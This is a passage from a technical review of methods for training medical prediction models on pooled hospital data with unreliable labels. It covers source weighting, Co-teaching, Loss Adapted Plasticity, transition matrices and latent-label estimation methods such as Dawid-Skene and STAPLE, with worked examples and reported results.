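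Shen and colleagues examined two hospitals more closely. At hospital 199, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.842 on local data. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. Adding a sample of the same size from all the other hospitals left it at 0.842. Adding the closest three also worked best at hospital 443, but even the furthest three slightly improved an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, so the choice of hospitals may matter less for some models than for others.

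The effects on racial groups went in opposite directions at hospitals 443 and 199. At hospital 443, adding the three closest hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833 and cut the gap between the best and worst groups from 0.329 to 0.050. At hospital 199, worst-group accuracy fell from 0.750 to 0.500 and the gap widened from 0.198 to 0.448, even though overall AUC improved. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples are the cause. The drop at hospital 199 is consistent with this, since it could come from a group of four patients in which the model got three right and then two. These results don't show whether choosing similar hospitals helps or harms minority patients.

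### Comparing each source with a small trusted set

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, start from a small dataset whose labels the developer trusts. They measure how far each source $i$ departs from this trusted set $T$ by its discrepancy:

$$d_i = \max_h \left|\epsilon_i(h) - \epsilon_T(h)\right|$$

Here $h$ can be any classifier of the chosen type, and $\epsilon_i(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are its error rates on source $i$ and on the trusted set. The discrepancy is large if some classifier does well on one and badly on the other.

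The developer can estimate the discrepancy without trying every classifier by flipping all the labels in the trusted set, merging it with the source and training a classifier on the result. A classifier that fits this mixture well must agree with the source's labels and disagree with the trusted set's original labels, so the better the fit, the larger the discrepancy. The developer can flip the source's labels instead to check for classifiers that fit the trusted set but not the source.

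The method then chooses source weights $\alpha_i$, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, by solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The second favours using all the data, and is smallest when each source's weight matches its share of the examples. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance. As it approaches zero, all the weight goes to the source with the lowest discrepancy, which is the trusted set itself if the developer includes it. As it grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary pooled training. Konstantinov and Lampert choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the trusted set.

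Hospitals A and B can serve as an example. Suppose the pool contains 100 correctly labelled patients as the trusted set, 1,000 patients from A and 2,000 from B. The patients are alike everywhere, and a classifier can tell the ill from the healthy. The discrepancy then equals the share of wrong labels: 0 for the trusted set, 0.026 for A and 0.096 for B. With $\lambda = 1$, three possible sets of weights give these results:

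| Weights (trusted set, A, B) | Discrepancy term | Sample-size term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3%, 32%, 65% (ordinary pooling) | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 16%, 84%, 0% | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.053 |

The best possible choice, shown in the last row, drops hospital B, although B has two thirds of the data. B gets no weight until $\lambda$ passes about 2.4. At $\lambda = 5$, the weights are 6, 50 and 44 percent, so A still counts for slightly more than B despite having half as many patients.

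Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products, classifying each review as positive or negative. Each product in turn was the target, with 100 trusted reviews of its own and 100 reviews of every other product. Training on the trusted reviews alone gave an average error of 30.1 percent. Pooling all the reviews equally raised it to 31.2 percent, while weighting them with the method reduced it to 28.9 percent. The gain over the trusted reviews alone was modest. A simpler remedy, standardising each product's data separately before pooling, gave an error of 29.8 percent, which was most of the improvement that weighting made over equal pooling.

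### What these measures miss

The classifier score barely reflects bad labels. In the example, hospital B misses 40 percent of its ill patients. A and B have identical patients, so without the labels the score would be exactly 0.5. With the labels, a classifier that used the gap between the hospitals' recorded rates of disease would score only about 0.504. Even an ideal classifier given each patient's true condition would reach only about 0.518, because the two hospitals' labels differ for a small share of patients.

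This may help explain why adding the label made almost no difference in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where the correlation was −0.301 without labels and −0.300 with them. The label is also only one column among many. An ordinary logistic classifier responds to differences in averages, so it would not detect that a hospital had shuffled its labels among its patients, because shuffling leaves the death rate unchanged. The label here is also death, which hospitals rarely record incorrectly. The study is good evidence about differences between patients but provides little evidence about label quality.

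The score also doesn't show which hospital would benefit more from the other's data. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, it is almost the same whichever one supplies the training data. By this measure, hospital 73 was among the three furthest from hospital 199, so 199 must have been about as far from 73. But a model trained on 199's data did better at hospital 73 than the local model, by 0.06. Hospital 73 had a death rate of 1.9 percent, or about 28 deaths in 1,500 stays, so it probably had more to gain than a typical hospital from data on deaths elsewhere.

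A model can transfer poorly even between datasets with similar inputs. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) plotted patients from eICU and two generations of the Boston database MIMIC, and all three appeared to share one general distribution. A model trained on the older MIMIC data still lost 4.1 to 4.8 points of AUC on the other two datasets, while one trained on the newer MIMIC data lost 1.0 to 1.8.

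A high discrepancy, like a high training loss, can come from wrong labels, but it can also come from a different labelling convention or unusual patients. The trusted set is also the reference standard. If B's staff had labelled that set as they usually do, B's discrepancy would be zero and A's would be 0.07, so the method would favour the hospital that misses more disease.

A small trusted set also adds noise. An error rate of 10 percent measured on 100 patients has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is more than hospital A's discrepancy. Taking the maximum over many classifiers makes this worse because it selects the largest chance difference. Konstantinov and Lampert found that a fairly small trusted set was enough in their experiments, but left open how large it needs to be.

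### The case for adding more hospitals

Developers often have no records from the hospital where a model will be used, so they can't measure how much its data differ from each source's. In that case, there is a strong argument for pooling. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, used 334,812 intensive care stays from four databases in the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, then tested them on databases left out of training.

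Models trained on a single database sometimes performed badly on others. The AUC of one kidney injury model trained on Dutch patients fell by 0.21 when it was tested on American patients. Models trained on three databases usually did about as well on the fourth as the best single-database model. This favors pooling, because nobody knows in advance which single database will be best. When the pool also included data from the target database, the model generally did at least as well as any single-database model.

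The remaining gap between pooled and local models varied. In the Swiss database, the pooled model's AUC for predicting death was 0.791, compared with 0.842 for a local model. For kidney injury, it was 0.683, compared with 0.826. Pooled models also tended to overestimate risk, so a new hospital would often need to recalibrate them. Recorded rates of kidney injury ranged from 18.6 to 41.7 percent across the databases, and Rockenschaub and colleagues couldn't say how much of such variation came from the patients and how much from data quality.

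They also tried five training methods designed to find relationships that hold in every hospital, but none consistently beat ordinary pooling. One, VREx, raised the AUC for kidney injury in the Swiss data from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in the other three databases, in one case from 0.804 to 0.656.

The journal version, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets* (2024), adds that good performance at a new hospital still depended on having compatible hospitals in the pool. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a Dutch study of readmissions and deaths after intensive care, gives an example of what compatibility can mean. One of its two training hospitals didn't perform heart surgery. For heart surgery patients at a third hospital, the model trained at the hospital without heart surgery had an AUC of 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the model trained at the other hospital and 75.9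 for the pooled model. For the third hospital's other patients, the three models were within a point of each other. The pooled model still overestimated the heart surgery patients' risk, giving them an average of 6.8 percent when the true figure was 2.2 percent.

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) measured the value of outside data by how many local patients a hospital would need before a model trained only on them matched one trained elsewhere. Across nine databases with 400,000 patients, the outside model worked best unchanged when there were very few local patients. With more local patients, it was better to adjust that model to the local data, and with enough of them, a model trained only on local data worked best.

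For five of the six main databases, the outside data helped as much as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Those limits are well above the 500 to 4,250 samples at which American data stopped helping the hospital in Dresden, perhaps because this pool was larger and more varied. Outside data helped least at a Chinese children's hospital, where they were equivalent to only about 100 local patients for predicting two blood values. A developer could have guessed that children would differ from adults, but the Austrian database was also unusually dissimilar, for no such obvious reason.

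Returns also diminish as the pool grows. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes a model trained on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China that can make predictions at hospitals outside its training data. Londschien and colleagues report that, in the same project, quadrupling the outside data gave about the same gain as doubling the local data. A hospital that can collect more of its own records may therefore find that more efficient than adding outside data.

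Most of this evidence concerns deaths, blood tests and events defined from routine measurements, so it doesn't show that pooling works when some sources are badly labelled. Konstantinov and Lampert tested pooling with unreliable sources more directly, using animal photographs divided among 59 sources and a trusted set, all of equal size. They corrupted some sources by shuffling labels, blurring images or damaging the data in four other ways. Ordinary pooling did about as well as their weighting method in 395 of 510 comparisons when 10 sources were corrupted, but in only 140 when 30 were. Each source held less than 2 percent of the data, so errors would do much more damage in a pool where one unreliable hospital supplies half the patients.

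## Giving unreliable sources less weight during training

Leaving a hospital out of the pool discards its correct labels along with its wrong ones. Hospital B's labels are right for 90.4 percent of its patients, so a developer might prefer to keep them but give them less weight. Konstantinov and Lampert's weighting method can do that, but it requires a set of trusted labels. Other methods don't need one and instead use the model's loss during training to assess labels.

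### Clean patterns first, wrong labels later

Neural networks usually learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained 100 networks from different random starting points for one pass through the data. The networks classified some real images correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time, so some were clearly easier to learn. When the team replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples looked like chance.

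A wrong label usually doesn't match the pattern in the other examples, so a network can fit it only by memorising that particular image. Networks do this later than they learn the correct labels. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains the delay in terms of gradients, the adjustments to the model that each example contributes. Correctly labelled examples of a disease push the model in the same direction, while randomly mislabelled ones push it in many directions and partly cancel out. As the network fits the correct labels, their gradients shrink. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), the wrong labels then have more influence on training than the correct ones, and the network starts to memorise them.

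In the earlier test on bowel tissue images from *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, an ordinary network trained with half the labels random peaked at 93.8 percent accuracy but averaged 52.3 percent over the last five training passes.

The small-loss assumption is that, early in training, examples with wrong labels tend to have higher losses than examples with correct ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a version of it for a simplified setting. In that setting, at the end of the early stage, every correctly labelled example has a loss below $\log 2$ and every mislabelled one has a loss above it. A loss of $\log 2$ means the model gives the recorded label a probability of one half. The result on early stopping requires the number of input dimensions to be at least on the order of the square of the number of examples.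 Developers also can't calculate when the early stage ends in a real project.

Timing matters because the loss becomes less useful for identifying wrong labels as training continues. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) used the loss to sort clean labels from wrong ones in a test on photographs with 40 percent of labels wrong. With one choice of cut-off, the F-score fell from 0.49 after 10 passes through the data to 0.29 after 60.

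### Co-teaching

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) turned the small-loss assumption into a widely used training method. It trains two networks side by side, and in each batch, each network selects the examples with the smallest losses for the other to train on. The networks exchange selections because a network that chose its own examples would reinforce its own mistakes, and two networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes.

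The share of each batch that the networks keep after $T$ passes is

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min(T/10,\ 1)$$

where $\tau$ is the share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assume the developer knows. If 45 percent are wrong, the networks start with every example and keep only 55 percent from the tenth pass onwards.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the method raised accuracy from 48.9 to 74.0 percent when half the labels were random errors. With 45 percent of labels changed to one wrong class, it raised accuracy from 49.5 to 72.6 percent.

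These gains depend on dropping about the right number of examples. In a test on handwritten digits with half the labels wrong, accuracy was 75.9 percent when the networks dropped a share of examples equal to half the error rate, and 91.3 percent when the share equalled the error rate. Accuracy was highest, at 98.6 percent, when they dropped 1.25 times the error rate, and fell to 79.4 percent at 1.5 times. Developers of a hospital pool rarely know the error rate well enough to choose the right share.

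Co-teaching also ignores where an example came from. If hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of patients, 6.1 percent of the pooled labels are wrong, and Co-teaching with the right settings would drop about that share of each batch. It might drop more of B's patients because their losses are higher, but B's record of wrong labels would not affect whether it keeps the next patient from B.

### Loss Adapted Plasticity

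The training method proposed by Capstick and colleagues, Loss Adapted Plasticity (LAP), uses that record. It keeps a counter $C_s$ for each source, starting at zero, and updates it during training as follows:

1. Store the source's average loss in each of the last 25 batches that included its examples, and take the mean of these values, $\mu_s$.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu_{-s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{-s}$ of the stored losses from all the other sources, giving less weight to sources that already look unreliable.
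3. Add 1 to the counter if $\mu_s > \mu_{-s} + \lambda\sigma_{-s}$. Otherwise subtract 1, but never go below zero.
4. Multiply the source's gradients by $1 - \tanh^2(0.005\,\delta\,C_s)$.

The leniency $\lambda$, usually 0.8, sets how far a source's loss must exceed the others' before the source counts as suspicious. The strength $\delta$, usually 1, sets how quickly a suspicious source loses influence. With $\delta = 1$, a source with a counter of 100 has a weight of about 0.79, a counter of 200 gives 0.42 and a counter of 400 gives 0.07. A counter of 10 still gives more than 0.99, so a short run of high losses due to chance barely reduces the weight.

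The weighting in step 2 prevents one very unreliable source from masking several moderately unreliable ones. At first, a source with random labels raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so a source with a few errors stays below the threshold. As the worst source loses weight, the threshold falls and the next worst exceeds it. Capstick and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data from five sources with error rates between 0 and 100 percent, where noisier sources lost their influence sooner.

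Hospitals A and B show how the method treats a source that is only moderately unreliable. Suppose that early in training the model gives every ill patient a probability of 0.9 and every healthy patient a probability of 0.1. A label that agrees with the model then has a loss of 0.105, and one that disagrees has a loss of 2.303. The average loss is 0.16 for Hospital A, where 2.6 percent of the labels are wrong, and 0.32 for Hospital B, where 9.6 percent are wrong.

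If each batch contains 32 patients from each hospital, the standard deviation of A's average loss across batches is about 0.06. The threshold for B is then about $0.16 + 0.8 \times 0.06 = 0.21$, and B's loss exceeds it at almost every step. With 1,000 patients at each hospital, B's counter could reach 400 in about 13 passes, which would leave B with 7 percent of its original influence even though 90 percent of its labels are correct.

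This happens because the counter measures how long a source has been above the threshold, not how far above it is. B does influence the early passes, when the model is learning general patterns. Whether it makes sense to ignore B after that depends on how much the model still has to learn from B's patients.

### Tests with artificial errors

Capstick and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 at random into ten sources and corrupted four of them completely. These are some of the resulting accuracies, in percent:

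| Fault in four of the ten sources | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | LAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| Random labels | 57.5 | 54.4 | 62.7 |
| One label for every image in a batch | 51.8 | 51.8 | 63.2 |
| Random noise added to the images | 57.5 | 57.6 | 59.6 |

With random labels, LAP recovered about half of the accuracy that ordinary training lost. Full recovery couldn't be expected, because even perfect detection of the unreliable sources would have left only six useful ones to train on. LAP did no measurable harm when nothing was wrong with the data.

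The comparison put Co-teaching at a disadvantage. Each batch came from a single source because ARFL, a federated method in the same comparison, required it. Capstick and colleagues also left the share of examples that Co-teaching drops at its default of 20 percent, because they assumed that the error rate was unknown. Co-teaching therefore kept 80 percent of a batch even when every label in it was random. In a second experiment with mixed batches, Co-teaching reached 61.4 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for ordinary training and 66.5 percent for LAP.

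Another result from that experiment raises doubts about how much the source information contributed. When Capstick and colleagues treated every image as its own source, LAP still reached 66.5 percent accuracy with random labels. This is surprising, since knowing the source should help most when all of a source's labels are bad. Grouping the images into ten sources did help when the noise was in the images themselves, raising accuracy from 60.6 to 63.6 percent.

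The benefits were also much smaller at lower error rates. The team added LAP to RRL, another method for noisy data, and varied the number of faulty sources and their error rates. When six of ten sources were entirely wrong, accuracy rose by 11.6 percent. When the same six were 25 percent wrong, it rose by 0.02 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Capstick and colleagues think LAP may have cut off these sources while the model could still learn from them, and suggest a higher leniency. Hospital B's error rate is lower still, so reducing its weight this way may gain little.

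LAP's advantage was greatest late in training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, five of the ten sources had either random labels or damaged images. Top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class was among the model's top five guesses) peaked at 68.1 percent with ordinary training and 70.6 percent with LAP. Over the last ten passes, it averaged 43.0 percent with ordinary training and 66.3 percent with LAP.

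A developer could avoid most of that decline by stopping training early. Accuracy on held-back images peaked at the same pass whether their labels were clean or noisy, so a developer could decide when to stop even with unreliable labels. But ordinary training looked better than LAP when measured against the noisy labels, so a hospital that tested both models on its own unreliable labels could pick the worse one.

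The main medical test used PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 ten-second ECG recordings labelled by twelve nurses. Capstick and colleagues treated each nurse as a source. The task was to separate normal from abnormal heart rhythms. Because the original labels were of high quality, the team corrupted the data from between one and eight nurses by flipping labels and adding interference to the recordings. The affected sources had noise levels spread evenly from 25 to 100 percent.

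With two noisy sources, about 10 percent of the dataset was affected, and ordinary training and LAP did about equally well. As the number of noisy sources grew, ordinary training got worse while LAP's performance barely changed. The test shows that LAP works on ECGs, but not that it can find a naturally unreliable nurse or hospital, because flipped labels don't resemble the errors of someone who consistently misses one kind of abnormality.

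Another test used real human errors, from the worst of several sets of labels that people had given the CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding LAP to RRL improved accuracy at every noise level. But the team still created the sources artificially, by choosing which groups of images would receive the bad labels.

### When every source has the same errors

If every source is equally noisy, knowing the source doesn't help, so LAP behaves like ordinary training. Hospitals that extract labels with the same software could have equally noisy labels.

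Capstick and colleagues tested LAP on film reviews that they had divided at random into ten sources. With no errors added, Co-teaching classified 85.1 percent of the reviews correctly, LAP 83.2 percent and ordinary training 82.8 percent. They suspect that the original labels contained some human errors, which the random division would have spread evenly across the sources. If so, Co-teaching could still find those errors because it judges each review separately. When the team gave four of the sources random labels, LAP classified 72.0 percent correctly and Co-teaching 67.2 percent.

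The LAP paper suggests combining LAP with a method that judges individual examples. On CIFAR-10 with random labels in four sources, adding LAP to RRL raised accuracy from 76.0 to 80.3 percent.

### Correct labels with high losses

Correct labels on hard or rare cases can also have high losses. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* explains that a model's confidence in the label of a hard case may rise only slowly. *FedRG* points out that differences between sources in the data themselves can also cause high losses.

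Averaging the loss over a whole hospital removes chance variation but doesn't solve this problem. Suppose hospital D labels every patient correctly but sees more early disease than hospital A. Again, 20 percent of its patients are ill, but the model initially gives half of those ill patients a probability of only 0.2. D's average loss is then about 0.26, which is above the 0.21 threshold that hospital B exceeded. D would begin to lose influence even though it has no wrong labels, and this would have the unfair consequences for unusual patients described earlier.

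D has some protection because its counter rises slowly. After 100 steps, D's weight is still 0.79, so the model has time to learn what early disease looks like. If D's loss then falls below the threshold, its counter falls too. The risk is greatest when D has too few early cases for the model to learn them in time.

Systematic errors can even give wrong labels a lower loss than correct ones. In the earlier example where B's readers catch only 25 percent of early cases, the model learns to give those cases a score of 0.25. A wrong negative label on an early case then has a loss of 0.29, while a correct positive label has a loss of 1.39. Co-teaching would tend to keep the wrong labels and discard the correct ones. Networks are thought to learn clean patterns first because label errors push them in different directions, but these errors all push in the same direction.

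Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, tested the assumption in a common modern set-up, where developers freeze a large pretrained image model and train only a small classifier on its output. The main dataset was ISIC2019, which has 25,331 skin images in eight diagnostic classes, the largest about 54 times the size of the smallest. They deliberately mislabelled up to 40 percent of the images, at random or by swapping similar diagnoses, such as melanoma and ordinary moles.

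The losses of clean and mislabelled images overlapped by 53 to 61 percent. The small-loss assumption still seems to work to a degree in Li and Wang's results, although they conclude that it fundamentally fails in this setting. With 40 percent of labels wrong, a random selection would be 60 percent clean. Selecting the 39 to 41 percent of images with the lowest losses raised that to 95.2 percent for random errors and 82.2 percent for swaps between similar diagnoses. Li and Wang prefer to keep images whose label matches the model's prediction, which gave 82.2 percent for random errors and 79.2 percent for swaps.

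More seriously, when 40 percent of labels were swapped between similar diagnoses, Co-teaching correctly identified none of the test images from the three rarest disease classes. Its overall accuracy of 68.1 percent could have hidden this failure. Its balanced accuracy, the average over the eight classes, was only 35.1 percent, compared with 53.6 percent for ordinary training. The failure didn't occur on a set of blood cell images with more balanced classes.

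With the same number of random errors, Co-teaching achieved a balanced accuracy of 50.5 percent, against 45.4 percent for ordinary training. When Li and Wang added no errors, Co-teaching did worse, with 63.2 percent against 68.4. Using it as a precaution on good data may therefore lower balanced accuracy, particularly if some diseases are rare.

### Real errors in medical labels

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* compared ten methods for noisy labels with ordinary training on seven medical datasets. Three of the datasets had labels from real clinical or software annotation:

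- DRTiD contains 3,100 photographs of the retina. Community health workers supplied the training labels for five grades of diabetic eye disease, and experts agreed on the correct grades.
- Kaggle DR+ is a larger retinal collection with the same five grades, which more than ten ophthalmologists helped to relabel.
- CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection described earlier, has training labels from software and test labels from radiologists.

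The benchmark reports accuracy in several ways. One uses the model from the pass that did best on a validation set with noisy labels, which a developer could do in practice. Another averages the last five passes. The table gives both, in percent, for ordinary training, Co-teaching and SCE, a method that changes the loss to make the model less sensitive to wrong labels:

| | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | SCE |
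|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD, chosen pass | 59.4 | 36.9 | 55.1 |
| DRTiD, last five passes | 46.4 | 38.3 | 56.0 |
| Kaggle DR+, chosen pass | 67.2 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| Kaggle DR+, last five passes | 65.6 | 62.4 | 65.9 |
| CheXpert, chosen pass | 34.3 | 35.8 | 38.2 |
| CheXpert, last five passes | 37.1 | 35.3 | 40.5 |

Co-teaching was worse than ordinary training in five of the six comparisons. On DRTiD, it did about as well on the first three grades but failed completely on the two most severe. In a screening programme, such a model would be useless for the patients who most urgently need treatment.

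On DRTiD, ordinary training with a well-chosen stopping point beat all ten special methods, even though the validation labels used to choose it were noisy. SCE was better when training ran to the end, and it was also better on CheXpert. Early stopping is therefore worth trying before more complicated methods, although it isn't always enough.

The benchmark's results on a set of skin images help explain Co-teaching's failures. With 20 percent of labels wrong, correctly labelled images from two rare classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images. Co-teaching discarded all the correct examples of both classes early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. Over the last five training passes, its overall accuracy averaged 73.1 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for ordinary training. With half the labels wrong, Co-teaching was more accurate, at 65.7 percent compared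 with 55.4 percent for ordinary training.

Co-teaching did best on the bowel tissue images, where the classes were roughly balanced. With half the labels replaced by plausible wrong ones, it averaged 86.5 percent over the last five passes, compared with 56.5 percent for ordinary training. It can therefore greatly improve results on a balanced dataset with many label errors, but it can worsen them on a dataset with fewer errors and several rare diseases.

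Accounting for rare classes can improve accuracy. The benchmark includes a modified version of DISC, which selects some examples and relabels others. The changes include a separate selection threshold for each class and adjustments to the loss and early training. Average accuracy over the last five training passes rose from 45.2 to 57.2 percent on DRTiD, from 54.0 to 68.5 percent on Kaggle DR+ and from 31.4 to 40.7 percent on CheXpert. Because several things changed at once, the thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

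None of the ten methods takes into account which source an example came from, so the benchmark doesn't directly test LAP. However, LAP relies on the same signal as Co-teaching, which it averages over each source.

### Weighting each kind of label separately

LAP gives all of a hospital's labels the same weight, although some may be much more reliable than others. For example, hospital B's positive labels are nearly as reliable as hospital A's, but its negative labels are much less reliable.

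Perantoni and Bruzzone (2025) use each source's transition matrix to handle unequal label quality in *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks*, a study of satellite images. During training, they convert the model's prediction of the true class into a prediction of the label that the source would record, then compare that prediction with the recorded label.

The effect on hospitals A and B is easy to calculate. Take a patient to whom the model gives a 90 percent chance of disease, but whose label is negative. Take another to whom it gives a 10 percent chance, but whose label is positive. The table shows how strongly each label pushes the model to change its mind, measured as the size of the gradient with respect to the log-odds of disease:

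| | Ordinary training | Label from A | Label from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative label, model 90% sure of disease | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Positive label, model 90% sure of health | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Because B so often misses ill patients, its negative labels lose most of their value as evidence, while its positive labels keep most of theirs. A single weight for all of B's labels can't reflect this difference, so it would either let the missed cases mislead the model or discard the cases that B's readers correctly found.

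Perantoni and Bruzzone tested the method on EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten land-use classes. They combined a small clean set with an unreliable source nine times as large. With half of that source's labels wrong, ordinary training reached 63.6 percent accuracy. Using one error matrix for the whole pool raised this to 89.3 percent, and using a separate matrix for each source raised it to 94.6 percent. With only 10 percent of the labels wrong, the accuracies were 94.4, 95.6 and 95.7 percent, so separating the sources hardly mattered.

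The method needs an estimate of each source's error rates. Perantoni and Bruzzone obtained theirs by training a classifier on the clean set and comparing its predictions with each source's labels. A rough estimate was often enough. In one test with 40 percent of labels wrong, a classifier with only 65 percent accuracy produced error estimates that raised the final model's accuracy from 81.2 to 92.4 percent. But they simulated the errors on images from a single collection. In data pooled from several hospitals, the classifier could also disagree with a hospital's labels because that hospital used a different scanner or treated different kinds of patients.

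## Estimating the error rates of each source

Perantoni and Bruzzone needed a small clean dataset to estimate how often each source was wrong. A developer without one can treat the correct label as unknown (a latent label) and find the error rates that make the recorded labels most probable. This approach is most reliable when several people have labelled the same patients, which is rare in pooled hospital data.

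### Several readers and no answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) set out the model that most later work builds on. In its best-known example, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and nobody knew the correct ratings. The model gives each rater a transition matrix and assumes that, among patients with the same true rating, one rater's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

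Anyone who knew the true ratings could find the matrices by counting, and anyone who knew the matrices could find the probability of each true rating with Bayes' rule. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess, often the majority vote, and alternates between the two calculations:

1. In the E-step, hold the error rates fixed and calculate the probability $q_i$ that patient $i$ has the condition, given everyone's labels.
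2. In the M-step, hold those probabilities fixed and recalculate the error rates, counting each patient as a fraction $q_i$ ill and $1-q_i$ healthy.

For yes-or-no labels, the M-step gives reader $r$ a label sensitivity of

$$Se_r = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, \tilde y_{ir}}{\sum_i q_i}$$

where $\tilde y_{ir}$ is 1 if the reader labelled patient $i$ positive and 0 otherwise. Each round fits the recorded labels at least as well as the last, but EM can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one overall.

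Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. At least two of the three called 76 of the men positive. These are the radiologists' estimated error rates, in percent:

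| | Sensitivity if the majority vote is the truth | Sensitivity from the latent-label model | Specificity from the latent-label model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 98.9 |
| Radiologist 2 | 75.0 | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| Radiologist 3 | 84.2 | 74.9 | 99.0 |

The majority vote understates the error rates of all three sources. If two of them miss an affected man, the vote counts him as healthy, so their misses are not counted as errors. The model estimates that about 92 men are affected.

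It also treats a lone positive reading differently depending on who made it. With these error rates, a man whom only radiologist 1 called positive has about a 27 percent chance of being affected. If only radiologist 2, who raises more false alarms, called him positive, the chance is about 6 percent. A majority vote would label both men healthy.

The estimates are rough because so few men were affected. The standard errors of the three sensitivities are 11 to 17 percentage points, so radiologist 2 may not miss more cases than the others. Walter and Irwig point out that radiologist 2 could be using different criteria, or that radiologists 1 and 3 could be making the same mistakes. The model estimates accuracy from agreement between the radiologists, so its results can't distinguish either possibility from poor reading by radiologist 2.

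Without further assumptions, estimating the error rates requires at least three readers. With three, there are seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence), and the counts of the eight possible combinations of readings supply exactly seven independent numbers. That leaves none to test whether the readers' errors are independent. A fourth reader would leave six for that test.

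Small samples cause another difficulty. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that EM often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's paper. A rater who saw only three patients in the sickest category and rated all three correctly would have an estimated accuracy of 1 for that category. Pullin and colleagues' software starts each rater with the equivalent of eight earlier ratings per category, 60 percent of them correct. If the true categories were certain, this would lower the rater's estimated accuracy to about 0.71.

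The same software offers a hierarchical version, which estimates typical error rates from all the raters together and pulls each rater's estimates towards them (shrinkage). Estimates for raters with few labels move the most because they are based on the least data.

### Outlines drawn by several readers

Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, applied the idea to outlines. STAPLE treats each voxel (a pixel in a three-dimensional scan) as a case with a yes-or-no label, and estimates each reader's sensitivity and specificity. It produces a map of the probability that each voxel belongs to the structure. Researchers still use the method to build reference standards. For example, *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation* used it to combine three physicians' outlines, then scored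 both the physicians and an AI model against the result.

STAPLE's weighting of readers often makes little difference. *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (Van Leemput and Sabuncu, 2014) proves that STAPLE's result is close to a simple vote count when there are many readers or when they all agree on large areas. The agreed background is usually so large that it makes the readers' error rates look alike. In tests on brain scans with five outlines per structure, the original version of STAPLE almost exactly reproduced the area included in at least two outlines. With 37 outlines, the threshold was about one in seven. The outlines came from automatic alignment with other people's scans, but the mathematical argument also applies to human readers.

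Leaving out the voxels that readers agree on removes this effect when there are few readers, but makes the estimates less stable. In one such version, with five outlines, EM missed the best solution in 55 percent of cases.

Small structures such as tumours are a particular problem for STAPLE. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) simulated five readers outlining an ellipse. When the ellipse filled 29 percent of the image, STAPLE had a Dice overlap of 0.91 with the truth and majority voting had 0.93. When it filled 5 percent, STAPLE fell to 0.28 and voting to 0.84. The paper attributes STAPLE's drop to a feedback loop in which a small structure lowers the estimated sensitivity, which shrinks the estimated structure further.

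STAPLE may instead have marked too much, since marking the whole ellipse and another quarter of the image around it would also give a Dice overlap of 0.28. That would agree better with the low voting thresholds found by He and by Van Leemput and Sabuncu. Whatever the cause, He recommends majority voting for up to ten readers. The simulation put STAPLE at one disadvantage, because its readers mislabelled scattered pixels at random, which people drawing an outline don't do.

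### Training the classifier at the same time

Dawid and Skene's model uses only the labels. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added the patient's scan by training a classifier as part of the same procedure. In the E-step, each patient starts with the classifier's probability of disease, $p(x)$, instead of the overall prevalence:

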